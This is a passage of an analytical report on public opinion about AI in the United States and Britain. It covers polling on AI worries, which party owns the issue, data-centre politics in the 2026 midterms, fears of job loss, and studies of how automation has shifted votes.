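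In Britain, YouGov grouped copyright under the theme of creative work, culture and ownership. Only 10% of interviewees raised this theme, the lowest share of all 14. But YouGov also scored, on scales of up to ten, how engaged people were with each theme and how positively they spoke about it. Creative work had the highest engagement score, 7.9, and the lowest sentiment score, 2.5. Job loss, which three times as many people raised, scored 2.9 for sentiment.

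An AI system calculated those scores from about 126 people's conversations, so small differences are unreliable. Still, a grievance that few people hold but feel strongly about fits Kustov and Dennison's idea of an issue public. A ranking by how many people are concerned will put such a grievance last, however hard its supporters lobby.

Harm to children also has no separate entry. YouGov counted it under misuse, with fraud and deepfakes, and neither the Fox News nor the AP-NORC results list it. The survey for King's College London analysed parents separately and found them much more likely to be worried than excited. A general question about AI will miss much of that worry, and parents who fear for their children may answer "misuse", "privacy" or "mental health", depending on the options the pollster offers.

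### Comparing the two countries

Americans seem more worried about AI than Britons, though perhaps not by much. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. The median across all the countries was 34%. Britain was also surveyed but was not among the five most worried countries. Survey method may account for part of the gap, because Pew interviewed Britons by telephone but let Americans answer online or by telephone, and some people express less negative views to a live interviewer.

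Americans and Britons appear about equally likely to worry that AI could threaten humanity. A YouGov poll in December 2025 found 75% of Britons concerned that it eventually could, and a September 2026 poll found 73% of Americans worried about human survival. More Americans were very concerned, at 38% compared with 29% of Britons. But the American poll came nine months later, and alarm was growing in both countries, so a British poll in September might have matched it.

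In both countries, voters on the left are more willing to restrain AI. In May 2026, YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* asked about a tax on work done by AI in place of people, which 47% supported and 20% opposed. Support was 55% to 58% among people who voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, 38% among Conservative voters, and 34% among voters for Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives. Reform voters were almost evenly split, with 31% opposed.

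That gap of more than 20 points is similar to the American one on the speed of AI, but the two are only loosely comparable because people on the right tend to dislike new taxes of any kind. Some of the Conservative and Reform voters who opposed this tax may favour strict safety rules. Support for the tax still exceeded opposition in all five groups of voters.

Americans broadly support regulating AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Because the Fox question included a downside of caution, it is stronger evidence than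 AP-NORC's list of goals. In Britain, Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, described the public as worried about AI and wanting it controlled.

Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI. In the same Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A voter who wants more regulation may therefore oppose a bill because it gives the job to the wrong body, which matters when Congress considers overriding state laws.

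Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI also varies by party. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and more Democrats trusted the European Union than their own country. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The shift followed a change of president, which probably explains some of it. Democrats who want stricter rules may hesitate to give new powers over AI to an administration they distrust.

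### What rising concern says about votes

American polling gives reason to doubt that concern about AI predicts votes. Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed flat, but the sharp rise Boudreau found in AI's standing as a policy priority came in 2026. Something other than the number of worried people must have changed. Those people may have become more intensely worried (there is some sign of this in the Gallup and Bentley series), or they may have connected their worry to something specific, such as a nearby building or a power bill.

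Even a large rise in concern about AI may change few votes. Suppose the 15-point rise in Pew's figure since 2021 is made up entirely of voters. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one in ten of them cares enough about AI to change their vote, and that half of those live where the candidates differ on it. Then 0.75% of voters switch. If they all move from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 1.5 points, enough to decide a close race. If some move in the opposite direction, the effect shrinks towards zero.

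In Pew's surveys, concern about AI has grown most since 2023 among adults under 30, who vote less often than older people, especially in midterms. It has fallen among those aged 50 to 64. Concern may therefore have grown more slowly among voters than among the public as a whole, or even declined.

Other issues also matter to far more people in Britain than AI does. The statistics agency ONS (2025) found in August 2025 that the issues adults most often called important were the cost of living (87%), the National Health Service (82%) and the economy (70%).

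Party loyalty can also cause worry about AI, rather than result from it, if Democrats grow more anxious because Trump supports AI. Pew surveys members of the same panel repeatedly, so researchers could check which came first. They could test whether, among people with no firm party loyalty in 2025, those already worried about AI were more likely than the rest to move towards the Democrats by 2026.

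## Whether any party owns the issue of AI

Democratic voters now worry about AI more than Republican voters do, but that does not mean Americans expect Democratic politicians to handle it better. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (July 2026) reported that 22% of adults agreed with the Democratic Party on AI policy, 23% agreed with the Republican Party, and 51% agreed with neither. On each of the survey's other eleven issues, including crime and abortion, 21% to 33% agreed with neither.

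By Pew's measure, neither party owned the issue of AI four months before the midterms.

### How a party comes to own an issue

Saliency theory holds that parties compete by stressing different problems. In the more usual view, they take opposing positions on the same questions and voters choose the nearest party. *Explaining and Predicting Elections* (Budge and Farlie, 1983) used saliency theory to explain election results in 23 democracies. *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies* (Budge, 1992) restated the theory using the parties' own election programmes. Only about one sentence in ten mentioned another party, and most of the text stressed the urgency of some problem, such as unemployment or law and order.

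Budge inferred that party leaders expect most voters to see one policy in each area as obviously correct and to know which party will carry it out. Voters expect a left-wing party to expand social services and a right-wing party to be tough on crime. So each party tries to draw attention to its own issues and says little about its opponent's.

*Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) tested a similar theory on American elections from 1960 to 1992. Petrocik found that candidates emphasised different problems and that voters' concerns influenced their choices even after accounting for the usual predictors. He traced a party's reputation to "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation". No party has much of such a history on AI, which few voters had thought about before ChatGPT.

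A voter can also associate a party with an issue without trusting the party to deal with it. *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, 2012) measured association and competence separately in Belgium. Respondents named the party they spontaneously thought of in connection with an issue, whether or not they liked its position. They also scored each party's competence, meaning how suitable it was to deal with the issue. In an online panel of Flemish voters, 95% associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59% gave them the top or joint top score for competence.

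The difference could matter for AI because Trump has championed the industry so visibly that many Americans may think of Republicans when they think of AI, and like them less for it. In Belgium, associating a party with an issue made people more likely to vote for that party if they considered the issue important. That result may not hold for a party that voters blame for the problem.

### Why a good reputation may win few votes

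In *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice* (conference paper 2005, journal article 2008), Bélanger and Meguid argued that a party's ownership of an issue should affect only voters who think the issue is important. They tested this with surveys from the 1997 and 2000 Canadian elections that asked people how important each issue was to them and which party would handle it best.

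The 1997 analysis covered 25 combinations of party and issue. Thinking a party was best on an issue significantly raised the chance of voting for it in 15 combinations among voters who called the issue very important, and in 10 among other voters. In 2000, the effect was significant in 18 of 30 combinations for the first group and 9 of 30 for the second. Ownership evidently matters more to people who care about the issue, though the results don't show that it matters only to them.

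The effect can also be small. In one of their examples, a typical voter thought Canada's Reform Party was best at protecting social programmes. Her estimated chance of voting for it was 70.5% if the issue was not very important to her and 72.1% if it was very important. Walgrave and his co-authors found that associating a party with an issue changed the probability of voting for that party by no more than a few percentage points on average.

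A party gains least from owning a positional issue, meaning one on which voters want different outcomes. Bélanger and Meguid point out that a voter who opposes tax cuts has no reason to support the party that is best at cutting taxes. Similarly, someone who wants a data centre in her town for the tax revenue will not reward Democrats for being good at stopping one.

A more basic criticism of the theory is that people who already like a party tend to call it the best at everything. Bélanger and Meguid found some evidence of this. In 1997, 29% of people who identified with a party named a single party as best on all five issues, compared with 16% of those who did not identify with one. They therefore excluded each party's own supporters when analyzing its vote. In the Flemish panel, competence scores correlated closely with how much people liked a party's ideas (0.68), while association was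 almost unrelated to liking. Polls on which party would handle AI better therefore partly measure which party people prefer.

### Which party Americans trust on AI

Polls from 2026 show anything from no Democratic advantage on AI to a very large one. They include the Pew survey, an April poll for Fox News, and two polls released by Climate Power, a campaign group that backs Democrats. Climate Power's *New Polling* (2026) reports a February survey by Blue Rose Research. In November the group released an exit poll by Hart Research.

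| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trust the party's members of Congress to protect communities from data centres' harms | 48% | 43% | Climate Power |
| April | Which party would handle AI better | 51% | 46% | Balara |
| July | Which party they agree with on AI policy | 22% | 23% | Pew Research Center |
| November | Advantage on data centres among battleground voters | 21 points | – | NJTODAY.NEWS |

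Democrats have no clear lead in the Fox News poll, because the five-point gap between the parties is within the gap's margin of error of about six points. The poll's three-point margin applies to each party's share separately. The margin on the gap is twice as large because someone who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two people.

Fox and Pew got such different percentages mainly because Pew let people answer "neither". In the Fox poll, only 3% named no party. Many of those who named one may have had no opinion of its AI policy and picked the party they usually support. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party, but 13% preferred the Democrats on AI, and independents favoured the Democrats by 54% to 46%, so party loyalty does not explain every answer.

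Bélanger and Meguid's results suggest that owning an issue may matter less to the vote when many voters see no owner. Almost a third of Canadians surveyed in 1997 could not name a party as best on crime, and ownership of that issue made no significant difference to the vote for three of the five parties. On AI, half of Americans sided with neither party. Some of them probably know roughly what both parties propose and reject it, rather than being undecided.

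The 21-point advantage in Hart's exit poll concerned data centres, not AI in general. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that, according to Climate Power, neither party had an edge on the issue in August. A party can hardly build a lasting reputation in three months, but Petrocik's theory also allows for advantages that come from incumbents' performance. Voters may have turned against Republicans on the issue because a Republican president was promoting data centres, and they could turn back under a different president.

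Climate Power had also spent those months trying to produce such a result. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reports that the group sent a memo in August to the Democrats' main campaign committees and likely presidential candidates. The memo advised them to say that Trump and Republicans had given data centres "a blank check" to raise bills and pollute. In the exit poll, battleground voters agreed by 56% to 20% that Trump and Republicans put data centres ahead of the American people. The question closely matched the memo's message, and a neutral pollster might have asked something else. That is a reason for caution, though it does not make the poll false.

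An AI grievance may also help the party that already owns the issue it falls under. In Pew's July survey, Democrats led by 14 points on environment and climate policy, Republicans led by 14 on crime, and the parties were almost level on the economy. If these reputations carry over to AI, a complaint about a data centre's water use should favour Democrats and a complaint about AI-assisted fraud should favour Republicans. A complaint about rising power bills should favour neither, unless one party can persuade voters that the other caused the increase.

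### How far ownership could move the result

A simple calculation shows how much the 21-point advantage could have changed the Democrats' overall lead. Let s be the share of voters whose choice the issue decided, m the Democrats' lead among those voters, and b what that lead would have been if the issue had never come up. The issue then changes the Democrats' overall lead by s × (m − b).

If these voters would otherwise have split evenly, b is zero and the change is s × m. About 3% of voters called data centres the most important issue, and 3% of 21 points is about 0.6 points. In the exit polls, over half called them a crucial or major factor. If that share is 55%, the same calculation gives about 11.6 points. Commentators could use these figures either to dismiss the issue or to credit it with a landslide.

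The larger number cannot be the effect of data centres on the vote, because many of the voters behind it already leaned towards the Democrats. A woman who has voted for Democrats for twenty years might dislike data centres, tell the exit poll that they were a major factor in her vote, and prefer Democrats on the issue. She would add to both numbers in the calculation even though data centres had not changed her vote.

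Earlier polls give an idea of how many such voters there were. Garin and Campbell (2026), in *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns' Messaging*, reported a Hart Research survey of voters in 51 competitive House districts, in which Democrats led by 49% to 43%. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put them ahead by 53% to 42% among likely voters nationally. Using those leads of 6 and 11 points as values of b gives these results:

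| Share of voters the issue decided | No earlier lead | Earlier lead of 6 points | Earlier lead of 11 points | Earlier lead of 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 55% | 11.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 0 |

The right value of b, the lead Democrats would have had anyway among people who called data centres a major factor, is probably higher than 6 or 11 points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres, so this group was probably more Democratic than voters as a whole. If b was 21 points, the issue gained Democrats nothing.

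Even the smaller changes in the bottom row assume that an issue decided the vote of everyone who called it a "major factor". But voters could give several issues that rating, and the exit poll's shares for five of them add up to 382%. If each of the five decided the votes of everyone who gave it that rating, and Democrats made a net gain of only 10 points among those voters, the five together would move the national lead by 38 points.

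*How much does issue salience matter?* (Adams, Merrill and Zur, 2023) used surveys from the 2017 and 2019 British general elections to estimate how much weight voters gave to left–right ideology, European integration and income redistribution. It then recalculated each party's vote with each weight set anywhere from half to double its estimated value. These changes moved the parties' shares by roughly two to five points. An 11.6-point change in the American lead would require 5.8% of voters to switch from one party to the other. To cause that, data centres would have needed a larger effect than halving or doubling the weight of a long-established British issue, which seems unlikely.

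The 0.6-point estimate also has faults. It leaves out people like Carol, who name prices as their main issue but vote against a candidate because of a data centre. It also assumes that voters would otherwise have split evenly. If people who would have voted Republican switched because of data centres, b is negative and the gain is larger. The 21-point figure describes party preference on one issue among all battleground voters, who may differ from the 3% who cared most about it.

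If AI decided the votes of 10% of people, among whom Democrats already led by 6 points, the party would gain 1.5 points. An effect of about that size fits the evidence better than one of 10 points.

### Splits within the American parties

An issue that no party owns gives politicians outside the leadership an opportunity. The political scientists Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt call parties that exploit this "issue entrepreneurs". These parties take up a neglected issue that cuts across the left-right divide and adopt a position that splits their larger rivals' supporters. Doing this carries little risk for a party that has never governed, but a governing party has a coalition to hold together and usually prefers to keep talking about the issues that built it.

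Their main examples come from Europe, where opponents of immigration and the European Union grew at the expense of established parties. Researchers disagree about how much challengers achieve on their own. *The effect of associative issue ownership on parties' presence* (2015) contrasts studies in which challengers push new issues onto the agenda with others in which established parties largely decide how prominent those issues become.

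New parties rarely win seats in the United States, so politicians promoting a new issue tend to work within the two main parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is one example. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he and some other Republicans were worried about the unchecked spread of data centres and rising electricity rates. It also reported that observers saw a possible "populist wedge issue" for 2026. Trump, by contrast, sees the industry as critical to beating China in AI. PBS reported in September 2026 that his administration was helping technology companies build data centres and connect them to power plants.

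By August 2026, the split within the Republican Party was visible in its campaigns. Axios found that candidates' positions on data centres did not follow party lines, since some Republican candidates and leaders were proposing new restrictions. Politicians in both parties commonly demanded that companies not pass their costs on to consumers, and the White House took the same position.

Democrats disagreed about how far to go. Climate Power urged them to unite around the principles that companies should pay their own way, run on clean energy and give communities a real say. But in its memo, the group did not take a position on whether to regulate data centres or impose a temporary moratorium. Democratic governors have mostly tried to set conditions for building. Virginia's Abigail Spanberger, for example, gives data centres that invest in clean power priority access to the grid, according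 to the group's November memo. Voters who want no data centre nearby may dislike that policy as much as Trump's.

Mainstream parties can ignore an issue entrepreneur's new issue, oppose the newcomer's position or adopt it themselves, according to earlier work by Meguid that Adams and colleagues summarise. Many Republican candidates adopted the popular position on data centres. Britschgi, in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), called Trump perhaps the only national politician who still spoke positively about data centres.

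Democrats gained a large advantage on data centres even though candidates of both parties opposed them, perhaps because voters judged the Republican Party by its president. Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to Climate Power, told Axios that Republicans were politically saddled with Trump's support for the industry. A Republican candidate could neutralise the issue in his own race by opposing a local project, while his party's national reputation continued to fall. The exit poll measured opinions of the parties rather than of individual candidates, so the Democrats' 21-point advantage may overstate how much the issue helped them against Republicans who opposed local projects.

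Distrust of Washington also limits what either party in Congress can gain from the issue. In Climate Power's February survey, 66% of voters trusted their governor to protect communities from data centres, while 48% trusted congressional Democrats. Voters may therefore give some of the credit for controlling data centres to their governor, whether Democrat or Republican.

### What British parties offer

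British evidence covers trust in individual leaders better than the choice between parties. In January 2025, after the Labour government announced major AI policies, the pollster Survation asked 1,072 adults whether they trusted Keir Starmer to ensure that AI benefited society as a whole. Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) reported that 55% did not and 35% did.

Starmer's rating shows that Labour had not won the public's confidence on AI, but people may not have preferred anyone else. Britons distrust party leaders on most things. When Ipsos (2026) asked in July about plans for changing Britain generally, 30% had confidence in Andy Burnham, 27% in Reform UK's Nigel Farage and 26% in the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch. The leaders of the Greens and Liberal Democrats scored lower. If a poll question named all five parties and included "none of them" and "don't know", many people would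 probably choose one of those two answers.

Voters have only a limited choice between the parties on AI safety. The Conservatives hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up an institute to test advanced models, but did not pass a law to regulate them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Liberal Democrats proposed a regulatory framework for all sectors, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach in line with European rules. These promises differ in strength, but none of the four parties campaigned against making AI safe.

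Some of the sharper disagreements are within parties. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* described politicians across Westminster as divided over whether to speed up the use of AI or address worries about jobs, misinformation and privacy. Labour voters were the most likely to use AI assistants, but they were also among the groups in which a majority supported a tax on work done by AI. A Labour government could therefore claim to be following its supporters whether it promoted the technology or restrained it.

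Britain has several parties that could act as issue entrepreneurs, and some evidence suggests they have an opening. Diffusion.Au found that people who had left Labour since 2024 were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. They saw more risks, felt less protected and were more likely to think the technology was moving too fast. Defectors who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who did not tended to move to Reform.

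AI may have had little to do with these moves. People who feel unprotected by the government could have left Labour because of housing, immigration or their wages, and have become anxious about AI for the same reasons. Even if AI pushed some of them away, they split between Reform and the Greens, and neither party can own an issue on which worried voters disagree about whether to trust the state to solve it.

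### Is AI becoming partisan?

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI, but the issue still divides American voters less than older issues do. In an August 2026 survey by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, according to Talking Points Memo. The 24-point gap between the parties is large, but a narrow majority of Republicans was still opposed.

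The parties may disagree more about what government should do than about whether AI is dangerous. NatCen, a British research institute, cites American studies in which conservatives tended to view AI as risky but opposed regulatory oversight. A Republican and a Democrat can therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still vote for candidates with opposite views on a testing law. The studies date from 2021 and 2023, before Trump's second term and the campaign against data centres, so Republicans may have changed their minds since.

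Partisan disagreement and issue ownership can also develop separately. If Republicans come to like AI because Trump does, the gap between the parties' voters will widen, but independents may still trust neither party. For Democrats to own the issue, people outside the party would have to believe that it handles AI better. A polling lead would be poor evidence of that if it appeared only when "neither" was not an option, or if it rose and fell with the party's general popularity. Pew's question is a better test. If the share who agree with neither party falls from 51% by the next presidential election, and most of the people who change their answer choose the same party, that party will have gained a reputation on AI that it did not have in 2026.

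A party's reputation for opposing data centres might not extend to the safety of AI models. Climate Power's three principles concern electricity, pollution and local consent, and a party could win votes with all three without a policy on testing AI models.

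## Job loss

Job loss ranks near the top of most lists of what worries people about AI. Mills reported that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just beginning. Some seemed worried about taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make worthless. Asked at a webinar after the election how policymakers could respond, Mamo said he didn't think "we have a robust policy response set of answers yet".

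Fear of job loss, the most familiar economic fear about AI, may not decide votes. One reason is the lack of an answer. Another is that most workers expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own.

### Fear for the economy and fear for one's own job

For King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Opinium surveyed four separate samples in the second half of April 2026: 2,000 UK adults, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. Among workers, 69% worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38% worried that AI would replace them in their own job, and 55% did not. Students and employers were nearly as worried as workers about the economic impact.

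These answers are consistent, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, the nine workers in ten who kept theirs might all still suffer from the recession that followed. Half of the public thought such a recession would be worse than a normal one, because AI would keep improving and taking more jobs before workers could recover.

Other British surveys covered people's own jobs. The Work Foundation cited official figures for June 2026 showing that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points from a year earlier. About a third thought AI could put their job at risk, as did nearly half of those under 50. *Over Half of UK Adults Worried About AI's Impact on Their Job* (Jackson, 2025) reported a Survation poll of 2,600 adults, commissioned in the summer of 2025 by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. In the United States, Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens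 their jobs* (2026) reported a poll of workers by HarrisX and Merit America, an organisation that trains people for better-paid work.

| Survey | Jobs in general | The respondent's own job |
|---|---|---|
| King's College London, UK workers, April 2026 | 69% worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | 38% worried that AI would replace them |
| Work Foundation, UK adults, June 2026 | 54% worried about employment, from any cause | About 33% thought AI could put their job at risk |
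| TUC, UK adults, summer 2025 | – | 51% concerned about the impact of AI and new technologies |
| Axios, US workers, January 2026 | – | 52% fearful or unclear about how AI could affect their jobs |

The two figures above 50% come from broader questions. The TUC's question covered other new technologies as well as AI, and people who expected worse pay or conditions could also say yes. The American figure combines people who were afraid with people who didn't know. A better estimate is that about a third of British workers fear AI will replace them, and only 16% told Opinium they were very worried about it.

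The TUC poll also suggests that concern about AI's effect on jobs is about equally common among voters of different British parties. HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds* reports that 52% of Labour voters, 49% of Conservatives and 52% of Reform voters were concerned. Age made more difference, with 62% of people aged 25 to 34 concerned.

People who feel safe in their own jobs may still vote on unemployment, since voters often judge a government more by the national economy than by their own finances. But voters can then blame a weak economy on many things other than AI, including taxes, interest rates and government incompetence.

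### Jobs that never appear

Suppose an insurance company used to hire 20 trainees a year. AI now drafts its routine letters, so the company hires 12. Nobody has lost a job, so newspapers have no layoff to report. The other eight people apply elsewhere and never find out that the company would have hired them, so they may blame the economy or themselves rather than AI.

In the survey for King's College London, 22% of British employers said they had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI, from 9% of small employers to 29% of large ones. Nearly half of the public knew that advertised entry-level vacancies had fallen since 2022, but only 10% named AI as the main cause, while 31% blamed a combination of causes. Among university students, who will soon be looking for those jobs, 19% named AI as the main cause.

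The public has good reason to be unsure whether AI is causing job losses. Employers also cut entry-level hiring when business is slow, and the Work Foundation reported that the labour market was weakening and that 12% of employers had made redundancies in the past year. It called the wider evidence on whether AI was driving unemployment inconclusive. Employers' own explanations cannot settle the question, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI, while one that fears a backlash may prefer to blame weak demand.

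Employers also describe AI's effects more favourably than the public does, so a government that wanted to avoid discussing job loss could cite their views. Of the employers surveyed, 56% said AI was mainly assisting workers and 12% said it was mainly replacing them. Among the public, the figures were 24% and 32%.

Job loss from AI probably sways fewer voters because it has no obvious culprit. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa et al., 2026) describes an earlier study of support for candidates who promised to protect workers. Automation and AI did not increase that support as offshoring did. When a company moves a factory to Mexico, its workers can blame that decision. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar et al., 2025) cites research in which workers kept blaming trade and immigration for their insecurity, even where automation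 might have been responsible.

### What industrial robots did to votes

Automation can change elections without becoming an election issue if workers blame foreigners for jobs lost to machines. Two studies of industrial robots suggest this has happened.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) examined individual voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used employment patterns from before robots spread to estimate how likely each voter would have been to work in each occupation. They didn't rely on current occupations because robots might already have pushed some voters out of more vulnerable ones. A 30-year-old security guard, for example, might have become a welder if he had been born earlier. They combined these probabilities with a score for how easily machines could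 do the work of each occupation and with the pace of robot adoption in that country and year.

A study by three Bocconi University professors found that people more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, which oppose immigration and are often impatient with representative democracy. Voters at the 75th percentile of vulnerability were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than those at the 25th, a large difference given that average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5%. The radical left also gained, but much less. The estimates account for opposition to immigration and fear of losing status, so automation seems to have had an effect beyond those attitudes.

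In the United States, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump to win in 2016. They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and estimated each zone's exposure to robots:

Eⱼ = Σ lᵢⱼ × ΔRᵢ

Here l is the share of zone j's workers employed in industry i, and ΔR is the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015. A zone with many car factories has high exposure if carmakers across the country bought robots. The study then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

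Places that acquired robots might have been turning to Trump for other reasons, such as a local recession. To reduce the influence of such factors, Frey and his co-authors predicted each zone's exposure from its mix of industries in 1980, which events shortly before the election could not have affected. Their preferred estimate is that each extra robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by 1.3 points. Average exposure rose by 0.82 robots per thousand workers, which implies that robots accounted for about 1.1 points of the average Republican gain of 5.9 points.

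A gain of that size could have decided the election, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that robots affected votes. If exposure had grown by 95% less, they calculated, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, so the result depends heavily on the estimated size of the effect. A simpler regression with the same controls, which does not use the 1980 industries, puts the effect at about 0.5 points per robot. With an effect of that size, the same reduction in exposure growth would have cost Trump Michigan, but he would have kept the other two states and the presidency.

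### Why offices may not follow factories

Robots mostly replaced factory workers, and the robot counts in the American study leave out software. Frey and colleagues cite evidence that robots reduced employment and wages, especially among blue-collar workers without degrees, many of whom moved towards the Republicans in 2016. By contrast, 45% of graduate workers in the survey for King's College London were concerned about AI's effect on their own job, compared with 34% of other workers.

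Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that white-collar and junior jobs are the most exposed to AI, so the workers at risk tend to be young, urban Democratic voters. He is unsure how much this matters, because anxiety about jobs usually drives politics more than job losses do. If he is right about who is exposed, Democrats have less to gain from these workers than the size of the group suggests, because many already support the party.

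The political effect of job loss also depends on where workers live. Factory workers were concentrated in a few industrial areas, including parts of Michigan and Pennsylvania where small shifts in votes decided the presidency. Office workers are spread across large cities that one party usually wins easily, and they live alongside people whom AI has made richer. Anelli and colleagues found that regional averages hid some of the distress that robots caused, because winners and losers lived in the same places. Averages probably hide more of the distress among office workers, so researchers will need data on individuals to see whether AI is changing votes.

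The evidence so far on AI and actual votes points in the opposite direction from the robot studies. Antoniades and colleagues compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using job advertisements to measure how much AI had increased local demand for workers. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring, equivalent to about a 0.1% increase in the share of vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 points. They suggest that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and that AI jobs attracted educated workers who tend to vote Democratic.

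An effect of 3.4 points from such a small change in vacancies is surprisingly large. AI companies may recruit in places that were becoming more Democratic for other reasons, though the result held up in checks for robot adoption, import competition and Covid-19. The study measures jobs that AI created, so it is weak evidence of how people vote after losing a job. If voters were rewarding the president's party, the same hiring would have helped Republicans in 2026.

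### When people hear that AI will take jobs

Several experiments have tested whether warnings about AI and jobs change people's politics. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, ranging from 2026 to 2060 (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). People who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but they did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would come or whether government should respond with measures such as retraining.

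In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning each to a control group or to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, written as if by a politician. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

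The researchers also offered participants three Change.org petitions, which called for policies to promote AI, to protect workers from it, or to do both. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did, and just over half of those chose the balanced petition. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three percentage points less likely to say they would sign. The researchers conclude that politicising AI changes opinions but reduces mobilisation, which could explain why parties had avoided the subject.

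That reasoning may be out of date. Before 2025, few people had seen AI do a large part of their job, and forecasts are easier to dismiss than demonstrations. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, published in 2025, in which workers watched videos of AI performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers who have seen AI do their job may care more about restraining it than about receiving benefits after it replaces them.

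Using AI does not always make people fear for their jobs, however. In a study of 1,041 working-age British adults, *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some participants use generative AI. They did not feel that their jobs were at greater risk, and they became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. AI can evidently change what people want from government without making them fear for their own jobs.

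Anger about job loss could also turn people against politics in general. In experiments in the United States and Britain, people who read that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status.

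Jacobs's survey cannot show whether pessimism about AI or distrust of politicians came first, since gloomy people may expect the worst from both. A voter who thinks the system is rigged may support an outsider or stay at home, and legislators cannot clearly tell from either choice what that voter wants done about AI.

### What politicians said about jobs

Politicians have talked about AI and work more often since ChatGPT appeared, but they still do so rarely. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the American and British ones, between January 2023 and April 2026. They classified the speeches with an AI model and checked the results against human coding. The share of speeches that connected AI with work rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

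Most of the responses that speakers proposed were investment and support for adopting AI (55.2%), followed by regulation and restriction (21.8%) and training (20.6%). Compensation for workers, which ranged from unemployment insurance to shorter working hours, made up 2.3%.

Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI threatens workers. Radical-left speakers called AI a threat in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view, while conservative, liberal and radical-right speakers usually described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. In 2025, for example, a British Labour politician acknowledged that AI would displace people and then offered free AI training.

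The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is striking because its support grew among workers vulnerable to robots. Radical-right parties may keep winning votes from people whose jobs AI threatens while talking about immigration and national decline. If so, the grievance would affect elections without producing any AI policy. The parties could also change their position on AI if layoffs become more visible. Chueri and Törnberg's data end six months before the American midterms.

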